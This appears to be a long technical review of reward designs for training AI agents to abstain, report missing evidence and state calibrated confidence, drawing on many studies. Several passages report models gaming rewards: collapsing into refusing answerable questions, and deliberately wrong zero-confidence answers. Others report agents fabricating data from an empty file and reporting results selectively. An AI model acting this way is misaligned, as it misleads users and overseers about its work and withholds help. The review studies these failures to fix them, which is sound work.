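### Abstention as a shortcut

A policy that earns more for abstaining than for a wrong answer can easily raise its score by saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise answer wrongly. This takes less work than finding the right answer, which may require several searches.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a search agent with 3 billion parameters using a simple bonus, a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" whenever none of the sampled answers to a question was right. This rule never rewards abstaining on a question that the policy has just answered correctly, but the policy still learned to abstain instead of trying, and its accuracy improved less during training. In the final tests, an agent trained this way answered "I don't know" to 35.2% of questions and got 37.8% right, while an agent trained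 on correctness alone got 45.1% right. An agent rewarded with 0.5 for every abstention did worse still, abstaining on 53.1% of questions and getting 30.6% right.

Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't necessarily stop an agent from abstaining too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. The agent abstained on 1.7% of questions when that reward was 0 and on 99.9% when it was 0.05.

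Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how such a collapse can happen. They used the three-level reward to train models to answer factual questions from memory, and examined the groups of answers sampled early in training. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with other answers, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group, so the policy learns to abstain on hard questions before it can learn to answer them. Once every answer in every group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and training has no further effect. In the run with the smallest batch size, 64, the policy quickly reached 100% abstention.

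The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains why even a tiny bonus can cause this. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. These values are the same whether abstaining earns 1 point more than an error or only 0.05 more, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The size of the bonus matters only in groups that also contain a right answer, which may be rare early in training. The same reasoning would explain the sudden change between −1 and −0.9.

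The size of a penalty for errors can stop mattering in a similar way. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that already abstains so often that a group contains at most one real answer. In a group of eight, that answer's advantage is +√7 (about 2.6) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, however large the penalty. A developer might set a penalty of 9 points so that the model answers only when it is more than 90% sure, but because the gain and loss are equal in size, the effective threshold here is 50%.

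Che and colleagues also found that the collapse can spread to questions that a model is able to answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting a question, measured on 500 easy ones, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Training on the hard questions had caused the refusals, because the model kept attempting the easy ones in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard ones.

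Two features make this collapse hard to notice and hard to stop:

- The average reward improves. A model that answers everything scores below zero on such a mixture, and one that refuses everything scores exactly zero, so the training curve rises while the model becomes useless.
- The usual penalty for drifting away from the reference model stops working. If the model attempts a question with probability p, both the reward's pull and this penalty's pull are proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so both forces fade together.

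A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as fast but started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. That was a single run, and few developers would wait that long.

TruthRL may have avoided total collapse because its training questions were easier for its models. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents answered more CRAG questions correctly than incorrectly, so answering every question would have scored above zero. By contrast, the untrained Llama in *KARL* got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. Che and colleagues also suggest that curated data or retrieved documents could explain TruthRL's success.

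Preparatory training also helps, because an agent that already knows how to search has more to gain from trying. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first had one agent imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. When they then gave it a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, it refused only 23.9% of the time, and 48.8% of its answers were right.

### Paying for abstention only at the right time

*BAPO*, published in January 2026, keeps the 0.5 bonus but controls when the policy can earn it:

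1. The policy makes eight attempts at each question. The bonus is available only if none of them earns any reward for correctness.
2. In the first stage of training, the bonus is normally off, so the policy has to learn to search. It comes on only when fewer than 5% of the answers are "I don't know".
3. When accuracy on a separate set of questions has stopped improving for five steps, the second stage begins and the bonus is on by default. If a group contains neither a right answer nor an "I don't know", the policy makes up to two more rounds of attempts.
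4. Even in the second stage, the bonus is off for any question on which the eight attempts give four or more different answers.

Without the 5% floor, the policy stopped answering "I don't know" altogether in the first stage. It didn't start again in the second stage, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the policy no longer produces.

The fourth rule is stranger than the others because Liu and colleagues treat disagreement between attempts as a sign that the policy is still exploring and shouldn't give up yet. Their bonus therefore mainly applies when the policy keeps giving the same few wrong answers. Disagreement is usually a sign that a model is unsure, and the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested made a model abstain for that reason. The evidence for Liu and colleagues' rule is thin, since dropping it lowered accuracy only from 44.8% to 43.3%.

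The full method worked well. The table shows averages over four question sets, with 725 questions in total. The agents trained on correctness alone never abstained.

| Model size | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, BAPO | Share of attempted answers that were right, BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.1% | 44.8% | 52.9% |
| 7 billion | 51.7% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.6% | 54.0% | 65.7% |

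The losses in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The model trained on correctness alone failed about 77% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model refused, even with five attempts. The remaining refusals were probably unnecessary.

One example closely resembles a research agent's problem of missing evidence. The question asks where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born, and the searches found nothing about the film. The 14-billion-parameter agent trained only on correctness noted this, but then treated an Argentine director from the search results as the film's director and answered "Shanghai, China". The BAPO agent answered "I don't know".

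*KARL*, from April 2026, goes further by changing the sign of the reward for abstaining. If at least one attempt at a question is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, abstaining earns +1. To avoid the early collapse, the first stage applies this rule to only half of the questions. On the other half, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the policy learns nothing from a group with only abstentions and errors. The second stage applies the rule to every question.

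Gao and colleagues report these percentages on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

| Method | Llama, right | Llama, abstained | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, abstained | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Correctness only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Three levels | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
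| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

KARL produces more correct answers than the three-level reward, but also more wrong ones. If each error subtracts one point, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) and lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). Whether its balance between caution and usefulness is better depends on how bad an error is.

Both methods treat a single right attempt as proof that the policy can answer. If the policy has a 10% chance of being right on each try, about 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer, and KARL punishes abstention in those groups. A user would probably prefer "I don't know" to an answer that is wrong nine times out of ten.

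The method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, from July 2026, uses a graded estimate instead. Before abstention training, the researchers measure how often an ordinary agent gets each question right. If that share is p, abstaining earns

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. They also lower or raise this reward during training if the agent refuses much more or less often than expected. Without that adjustment, an attempt earns p on average, so answering pays when p > 1 − p^γ. With γ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with γ = 0.2 it is about 25%.

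At γ = 0.2, the agent that was first trained to imitate successful searches refused 19.2% of questions. Of the answers it gave, 66.2% were right, up from 55.9%, but its overall accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Refusals rose steadily as Zhang, Fan and colleagues raised γ, so developers can use this setting to choose how cautious the agent should be. The drawback is the extra work of measuring p for every training question.

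They also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data, as in the hallucination tax study, and got erratic results. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had first imitated successful searches refused only 1.8%.

### What the reliability scores miss

To compare agents that abstain at different rates, Liu and colleagues use a reliability score. If a is the share of all questions answered correctly and r the share refused, then the share of attempted answers that are right is a/(1 − r), and

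reliability = (1 − r) × a/(1 − r) + r × a = a(1 + r)

Suppose one agent gets 60% of questions right, gets 40% wrong and never abstains, while another gets 40% right, abstains on 50% and gets 10% wrong. Their reliability scores are equal, at 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, although the first agent is wrong four times as often. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the second agent would win by 30 points to 20 on a hundred questions. If each error lost three points, it would win by 10 to −60.

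The score is even less suitable for questions with no answer. No agent can get those right, so a and the reliability are both zero, whether the agent says "I don't know" 90% of the time or invents an answer every time.

*KARL* uses a similar formula, which simplifies to a + r(1 − r). It ranks the second agent slightly higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. On questions with no answer, an agent scores 0 if it always abstains or always invents answers, and gets the highest score, 0.25, if it invents answers half the time. These metrics may be adequate for comparing agents on answerable questions, but a developer who wants honest null results should look at the separate rates of right answers, errors and abstentions.

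### What changes when a judge replaces the stored answer

All of these rewards rely on a grader to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the results depend on its accuracy. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program, their model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. This was probably because the program rejected many correct answers for their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining. A research agent trained with an overly strict judge could learn to abstain too often in the same way.

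A lenient judge causes the opposite problem, and the more elaborate remedies may be more vulnerable to it than the simple three-level reward. In the blood-pressure example, suppose the policy writes eight reports, inventing a figure in seven and admitting the gap in one. The judge has no stored answer and has a 10% chance of crediting each invented figure.

The chance that the judge credits at least one of the seven inventions is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. In that case, KARL's rule treats the question as answerable and gives the honest report −1, the same as the inventions the judge caught. BAPO's rule withholds the bonus, so the honest report earns 0 while each credited invention earns 1. Under the three-level reward, an invention earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the honest report earns 0. The honest report stays above the group's average unless the judge credits at least four of the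 seven inventions.

The three-level reward also fails once the judge credits more than half of all fabrications. Below that point, it has the advantage that a mistaken verdict on another report doesn't change the honest report's reward. The three-level reward could still lead to the collapse into constant abstention, so a developer would have to monitor the refusal rate on questions that do have answers.

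Gao and colleagues acknowledge that long-form writing needs finer scoring than a reward with only three outcomes provides. A developer could apply the three levels to each claim or rubric criterion, but an agent could then answer the easy parts of the report and write "no evidence found" for partial credit on the hard ones. None of these rewards depends on how hard the agent looked before it gave up.

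## Rewards for reporting that the evidence is missing

Under the abstention rewards described so far, an agent earns the same for answering "I don't know" after one careless search as after a thorough one. Most of those experiments also used only questions that have an answer, so an agent that gave up had always missed something. *EchoSpec*, from November 2026, changes both conditions by controlling what the agent can find.

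### Deleting the source

The agent searches a copy of Wikipedia divided into 21 million short passages. It can make up to four queries, each of which returns three passages. Its questions take at least two steps. One asks when the man who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. The agent has to find out that this was William Randolph Hearst, then find the passage saying he entered publishing in 1887. The researchers know which passage states the answer (the source) and which articles lead to it.

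They can therefore alter the collection and still know the right response. In some versions they rewrite the source to give a different answer, and in others they add up to eight pages repeating a false answer, the "echoes" in the method's name. They also make versions with the source deleted, where the agent should abstain. Deleting one passage is often not enough because other passages may contain the same fact, so a program searches for the answer in up to four rounds and hides the passages that reveal it. If any still turn up after that, the researchers drop the question.

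They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary answer-matching reward, following the recipe of Search-R1, an openly published search agent. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, and before training it did so on 47% of the questions with a deleted source. Within 100 training steps, the abstention rate on these questions fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

The 47% overstates how well the untrained model noticed missing evidence. The models tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the source was missing than when it was present. Some abstentions were justified even when the source was present, since the untrained model answered only about 18% of those questions correctly and must often have failed to find the source. But training mostly removed a general tendency to abstain, because the model had little ability to recognize missing evidence in the first place.

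### What each response earns

To restore abstention, the researchers used this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, with the source among the retrieved passages | 1 |
| Abstention when the source is gone | 1 |
| Correct answer without having retrieved the source | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the source is available | 0 |
| Anything else | −λ |

They set λ, the penalty for an error, to 0.1. If the agent has retrieved the source, the exam rule applies, and answering beats abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or about 9%. Without the source, a correct answer is worth only 0.25, so the threshold rises to λ/(0.25 + λ), or about 29%.

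Both thresholds assume that the question has an answer in the collection. An agent whose searches have failed can't know that. Let u be the chance that the source is gone. Abstaining then earns u on average. Suppose the agent also has a guess that would have an even chance of being right if the source existed. Guessing earns

(1 − u)(0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.1) − 0.1u = 0.075 − 0.175u

so abstaining is better once u exceeds about 6%. In training, about one run in eight had a deleted source, and the share must have been higher among runs in which the agent found nothing. For an agent in that position, the full point for a justified abstention is a much stronger reason to abstain than the small penalty for errors.

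### A bonus for reaching the evidence

A separate bonus depends on what the agent retrieved:

bonus = 0.3 × (1 if it retrieved the source + 0.5 × share of the linking articles it retrieved)

The Flannery question has one linking article, which is about Flannery himself. An agent that retrieves only this article gets 0.15, and one that also reaches the passage on Hearst gets 0.45.

The bonus doesn't change whether the agent should abstain, because the retrieved passages are already fixed when it makes that choice. Suppose it has the Flannery article but not the passage on Hearst. If the passage exists, a wrong answer earns −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05 and an abstention earns 0 + 0.15 = 0.15. If the passage is gone, a made-up answer earns 0.05 and an abstention earns 1.15. The differences, 0.1 and 1.1, would be the same without the bonus. A bonus for giving a detailed answer would go only to agents that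 answer, so it would push agents toward guessing.

Effort also counted in an earlier stage of training, in which the agent imitated 3,582 examples of a larger model searching. The researchers gave the larger model a hint naming the articles to look for, then removed the hint from the examples. An example that ended in abstention qualified only if it included at least three searches.

In the main version, the bonus had almost no measurable effect. Without it, the agent abstained on 40.7% of the questions with a deleted source, compared with 39.6% in the matching run that used it. The bonus helped somewhat when the 7-billion-parameter model had to produce its own examples for the first stage. A developer can't compute this bonus for an open research question, because nobody has a list of the documents the agent should find.

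### How GRPO cancels the penalty

Standard GRPO can remove λ from the training signal, just as it can make the size of an abstention bonus irrelevant. If the same mix of two abstentions and six wrong answers occurs on a question that has an answer, the abstentions earn 0 and the wrong answers earn −λ, ignoring the bonus for evidence.

1. The group's average is −6λ/8 = −0.75λ.
2. Each abstention is 0.75λ above the average, and each error is 0.25λ below it.
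3. The standard deviation is λ√(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433λ.
4. Dividing gives each abstention an advantage of 0.75λ/0.433λ = +1.73 and each error −0.25λ/0.433λ = −0.58.

The penalty λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator in the last step, so it cancels. If k of the G outputs are abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) and each other output gets −√(k/(G − k)).

| λ | Abstention, divided | Error, divided | Abstention, not divided | Error, not divided |
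|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.075 | −0.025 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 9 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +6.75 | −2.25 |

The same thing happens on a question with a deleted source. Two abstentions that each earn 1 again get +1.73, and six errors that each earn −λ get −0.58.

A developer who sets λ to 0.1 wants errors to carry only a small penalty, so that the agent keeps trying. The division makes avoiding an error count as much as finding an answer. When the researchers trained with it, the agent was abstaining on 61–79% of the answerable questions within 50 steps.

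Subtracting the average without the division, as Dr. GRPO does, fixes this. At λ = 0.1, an abstention in the example then gets only +0.075. In a group with one right answer and seven abstentions, the right answer gets +0.875, so finding an answer again has far more influence than avoiding an error.

With this fix, raising the penalty λ made agents abstain more often. The researchers trained agents without the imitation stage at penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Abstention on questions with a deleted source rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on intact questions fell from 24.7% at the lowest penalty to 20.9% at higher ones.

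### Results on deleted evidence and ordinary questions

The table compares how often three agents abstained with and without the source. Search-R1 ran with a prompt that allowed abstention because it almost never abstains with its own prompt.

| Agent | Abstained, source deleted | Abstained, source available |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| EchoSpec, from Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 27.8% |
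| EchoSpec, from Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 25.0% |

For Qwen, the method restored much of the abstention that ordinary training removes, but it did no better than leaving the model untrained. The untrained model abstained on 49.2% of the deleted-source questions in the same tests. The trained agent's gap of about 10 points between the two columns is no larger than the best gap among the models in the earlier comparison.

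Llama is the more encouraging case. It abstained on 5.0% of the questions with a deleted source before training and on 52.5% afterwards, and the gap of 27.5 points is too large to come from general caution. But this was a single run, and the trained agent still gave an unsupported answer to nearly half of the questions with a deleted source.

One of these questions asks for a childhood nickname of the football player Colin Kaepernick. The agent trained on answer matching invented a plausible nickname. Search-R1 tried three versions of the same query and then hedged without clearly abstaining, which counted as an error. The EchoSpec agent ran three different searches, read several passages about Kaepernick's life, found no nickname in them and abstained.

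On seven sets of ordinary questions, the Qwen version of the EchoSpec agent got about 35 out of 100 right and 39 wrong, and abstained on 26. Search-R1 got 38 right and 62 wrong. The EchoSpec agent therefore made 23 fewer errors and gave 3 fewer right answers, which is a good trade for most uses. It still refuses too often, since Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions it refused, or about 6 in every 100 questions asked.

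### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

An agent that abstains can be more useful if it explains why. *Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, trains a 3-billion-parameter model to do this without searching, on questions that leave out information needed to answer them. In one problem, the model gets an equation for x and must find x² + y, but y is never defined.

On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of what is missing earns another 0.7. Any other response earns nothing. The check on the explanation works like this:

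1. Before training, DeepSeek-V3 writes a reference explanation for each unanswerable question, such as "the value of y is missing".
2. A program extracts the model's own explanation and turns the original question into one about why it can't be answered.
3. A small verifier model compares the two explanations as answers to this new question and marks the model's explanation correct or incorrect.

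The researchers trained with a strict verifier because it is harder to exploit, and used the stronger o4-mini for the final tests. Although a language model makes the comparison, the task is much closer to answer matching than to judging a report, because the verifier is given what the explanation should contain.

The table shows percentages on the main test set.

| Version | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained |
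|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained without the imitation stage | 65.1 | 8.5 | 53.3 | 12.5 |
| Trained without the reward for explanations | 64.5 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| Full method | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |

The full method improved on the untrained model in everything except needless abstention, which rose slightly. But the second row is a better comparison, because it shows what the same model could do when trained only on answerable questions. The full method's accuracy on answerable questions was about 10 points lower than that version's, and it abstained on a fifth of them instead of almost none.

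The reward for explanations raised the share of correct explanations by only about 5 points. Training the model to imitate examples by DeepSeek-V3 mattered much more. Without that stage, the model learned to answer "I don't know" but rarely explained why. Putting five examples in the untrained model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its share of correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4%. The gains in abstention were smaller on two test sets unlike the training data, at about 9 and 10 points.

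On answerable questions, the reward gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". This penalty keeps the model from refusing everything, and needless abstention rose to 36.2% when it was removed. But the penalty would be harmful for a research agent, because an agent that searched honestly and missed an existing source would score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting the failure. EchoSpec's reward scores the admission higher.

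### How automated reviewers score negative results

No one appears to have published a test in which an automated reviewer scores two versions of a paper that differ only in whether the result is positive or null. Such a test would be easy to run and would directly measure whether a judged reward favors positive results.

The closest evidence is in *LLM-REVal* (2025), which has since been updated with newer reviewers. It matched each paper about limitations or risks, such as a bias audit or a study of model failures, with a paper that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the papers about limitations 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 lower. These papers do not report null results, however, since an audit that finds a bias has succeeded. The comparison is also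 small, because the papers came from a pool of only 100.

In another part of the study, a research agent wrote 100 papers on the same topics as the human ones. Running all the experiments would have cost too much, so the agent predicted the results. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. The three reviewers still scored the agent's papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above the human ones. On the 15 pairs where the agent's paper had the largest lead, human judges preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the agent's in 33%. The reviewers had no way to detect that the experiments had not been run, so a reward based on their scores would have favored the papers without real results.

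Reviewers can also mark a paper down for a true statement unrelated to its results. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that naming an AI as the author lowered every automated reviewer's rating, by 0.22 to 4.12 points. Disclosing AI help with the writing or code had no significant effect.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that automated evaluators will select against null results unless they explicitly score how well a paper covers them. The argument is plausible, but the paper's numbers don't test it, because Chauhan assumes that evaluation favors positive findings by a factor of 1.2 and bases this figure on other biases of language-model judges, such as favoring the first or the longer of two answers.

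### What a judge would need to credit a null result

To reward a report for saying that evidence is missing, a developer needs some tasks that are known to lack an answer. If the agent searches a fixed collection, the developer could create these tasks by removing documents. *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, bases each factual criterion on particular documents. A developer could hide the documents behind one criterion, replace that criterion with one about reporting the gap, and train on both versions of the task. "Not found" would then earn points only when the documents were missing. This is harder on the live web, where a developer can't remove every page that repeats a fact. Certificates like those in ImpossibleRubrics could also define the honest answer, but somebody has to write one for each task.

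The judge also needs a record of the search, and the report has to state what the search covered and what it left out. Suppose a developer has hidden the only trial of the blood-pressure drug in patients over eighty. A rubric for the altered task might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the search found no trial in patients over eighty | 4 | The report, and a log showing relevant searches |
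| Names the registries and search terms used | 3 | The log |
| Says what the search didn't cover, such as unpublished trials | 3 | The log |
| Gives a figure for the effect in this group | −10 | The list of hidden documents |

An agent that writes "not found" without searching earns nothing, because each positive criterion depends on the log.

For experiments, *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) provides 33 tasks on which admitting failure is the only correct response. Some supply a data file with column names but no data. The agent can finish the task or quit with an explanation, and people grade the run against a checklist written in advance. Of 231 runs by seven models, 15.6% involved misconduct and another 18.6% had lesser flaws.

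When the data were missing, all seven models made up substitutes, though they didn't all hide it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened an empty file of sensor readings, reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, and issued a maintenance schedule for pumps and compressors that didn't exist. Removing the instructions that pressed the agent to finish cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining tendency to training, which is possible, but they didn't train any models to test this.

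It also helps to score honesty separately from success. *Into the Unknown* (2026) does this for 135 attempts by nine agents at open research problems. Only 21 attempts passed every integrity check, including the only complete one. A reward for completeness alone would have given the other 20 honest attempts the same zero as the 114 that failed at least one check.

However, such a reward should not treat all null results alike. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) distinguishes between a sound experiment that finds no effect, an experiment with a faulty method, and a case where nobody can tell which of the two happened. If all three earned full credit, an agent could get it by running an experiment too small to detect an effect.

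In human science, Registered Reports avoid this problem: a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of the difference may come from researchers choosing this format for riskier ideas, but the gap is large and suggests that more null results get reported when publication doesn't depend on the outcome.

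A developer could copy this by having the judge score an agent's plan and methods with the results hidden. A positive and a null result from the same experiment would then earn the same score. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that produced 166 papers in its first public run. The system already keeps what such a judge would need, because it writes a plan with success criteria before any experiment and stores the code and logs. It can also turn a failed hypothesis into a paper about a negative result.

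Hiding the results wouldn't stop an agent from misreporting them afterwards, so a second check would have to compare the finished paper with the log. That check should cover every run, including those the paper leaves out. *Beyond fabrication* cites two case studies from 2026 in which agents reported real results selectively instead of inventing them. An agent that runs ten experiments and describes only the one that worked conceals a null result, even if every number it reports is accurate.

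## Rewarding stated confidence that matches the evidence

An abstention reward lets an agent either answer or say "I don't know". An agent with weak evidence could more usefully give its best answer and say how likely that answer is to be right. To encourage this, a developer has to score the stated confidence as well as the answer, so that overstating confidence doesn't raise the reward.

### Proper scoring rules

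A scoring rule gives a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, one of the oldest proper rules, comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training reward from this rule and named the method RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

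c − (q − c)²

Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.33 |

An ordinary answer-matching reward would average 0.3 in every row, so the model could state 95% confidence at no cost.

If the chance of being right is p, the average RLCR reward works out as

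p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model earns the most by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The remaining p² is larger for answers more likely to be right, so the model still gains by looking for the best answer. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

The reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Answer matching gives all of them zero, but RLCR gives higher scores to answers with lower stated confidence.

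### Results on short answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed.

The calibration error was computed over ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. It is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size.

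| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on questions like those in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Little of this improvement came from the prompt, which also told the model to reason about its uncertainty. The same instruction lowered the calibration error of the model trained on correctness alone only from 0.37 to 0.34.

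The results on unfamiliar questions are less impressive. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question.

The same weakness appears in search agents. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, trained agents on two sets of questions and tested them on eight. Average calibration error was 0.518 with a correctness reward and 0.188 with RLCR, while accuracy was about 37% with both. RLCR's error was at most 0.10 on the two familiar sets but between 0.13 and 0.34 on the other six.

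Their own method did slightly better on average, at 0.178, although its reward is not a proper scoring rule. The reward adds the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, with confidence limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent with a 60% chance of being right would therefore get the highest expected reward by stating 0.9, so longer training might push stated confidence toward the two extremes.

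Xu and colleagues had agents state their confidence after the last search and again after answering. In all four models without calibration training, the confidence stated before answering was better calibrated. A research agent could likewise record how good its evidence is before it starts writing.

### Rewards that favor deliberate mistakes

If a scoring rule is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. RLCR avoids this by adding a point for correctness, but the point has to be large enough relative to the penalty. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With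 a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit for confident errors, it scores higher below about 65%.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
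|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Some responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0, similar to the collapse into constant abstention. But the doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of math problems, so a developer who tested only on that set would have missed the flaw.

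Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exam rule that subtracts t/(1 − t) points for an error. Suppose an examiner picks the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds. The model answers if its stated confidence is above t and otherwise abstains for 0 points. Its average score is then exactly the RLCR reward. A three-level reward of +1, 0 and −1 trains the model for a single threshold of 50%, whereas RLCR trains it for all thresholds at once and lets the user choose one later.

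The reward works less well for questions that have no answer. Every attempt at such a question counts as wrong, so a model can score at most 0, by stating 0% confidence. An invented figure with 0% confidence then scores the same as "not found" with 0% confidence. A developer could instead count "not found" as correct, so that the model scores highest by giving that answer with 100% confidence, but someone has to know that the question has no answer. Tan and colleagues leave open which treatment is better. For a research report, counting "not found" as correct is clearly better, because few readers want a figure in which the agent has no confidence.

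### A confidence for each claim

A report needs more than one confidence figure, because some of its claims are much better supported than others. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to split its response into single claims and give each a confidence. Their method, CURE, starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and works in four steps:

1. The model imitates about 3,000 examples of the format. A program checks the claims in these examples against web evidence, and a larger model adjusts the confidences to match: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
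2. GRPO rewards claims that are relevant, can be checked on their own and match the model's reasoning.
3. The model writes four responses to each prompt. The researchers take the one with the worst Brier score, and the larger model corrects its confidences without changing the claims. The model then learns to prefer the corrected version through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse texts.
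4. GRPO rewards true claims. A supported claim earns 0.4 and an unsupported one loses 0.6. This update skips the text that expresses confidence, so that it doesn't undo the third step.

When the trained model answers a question, a program drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8. The model then writes its response from the remaining claims and prints the confidence beside each one.

The reward in the last step follows the exam rule. A claim with chance p of being supported adds p − 0.6 to the reward on average, so including it helps only if p is above 0.6.

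The table compares CURE with L2RF, an earlier method that rewards precision, detail and relevance. It also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test set | Claims supported, L2RF | Claims supported, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
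| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
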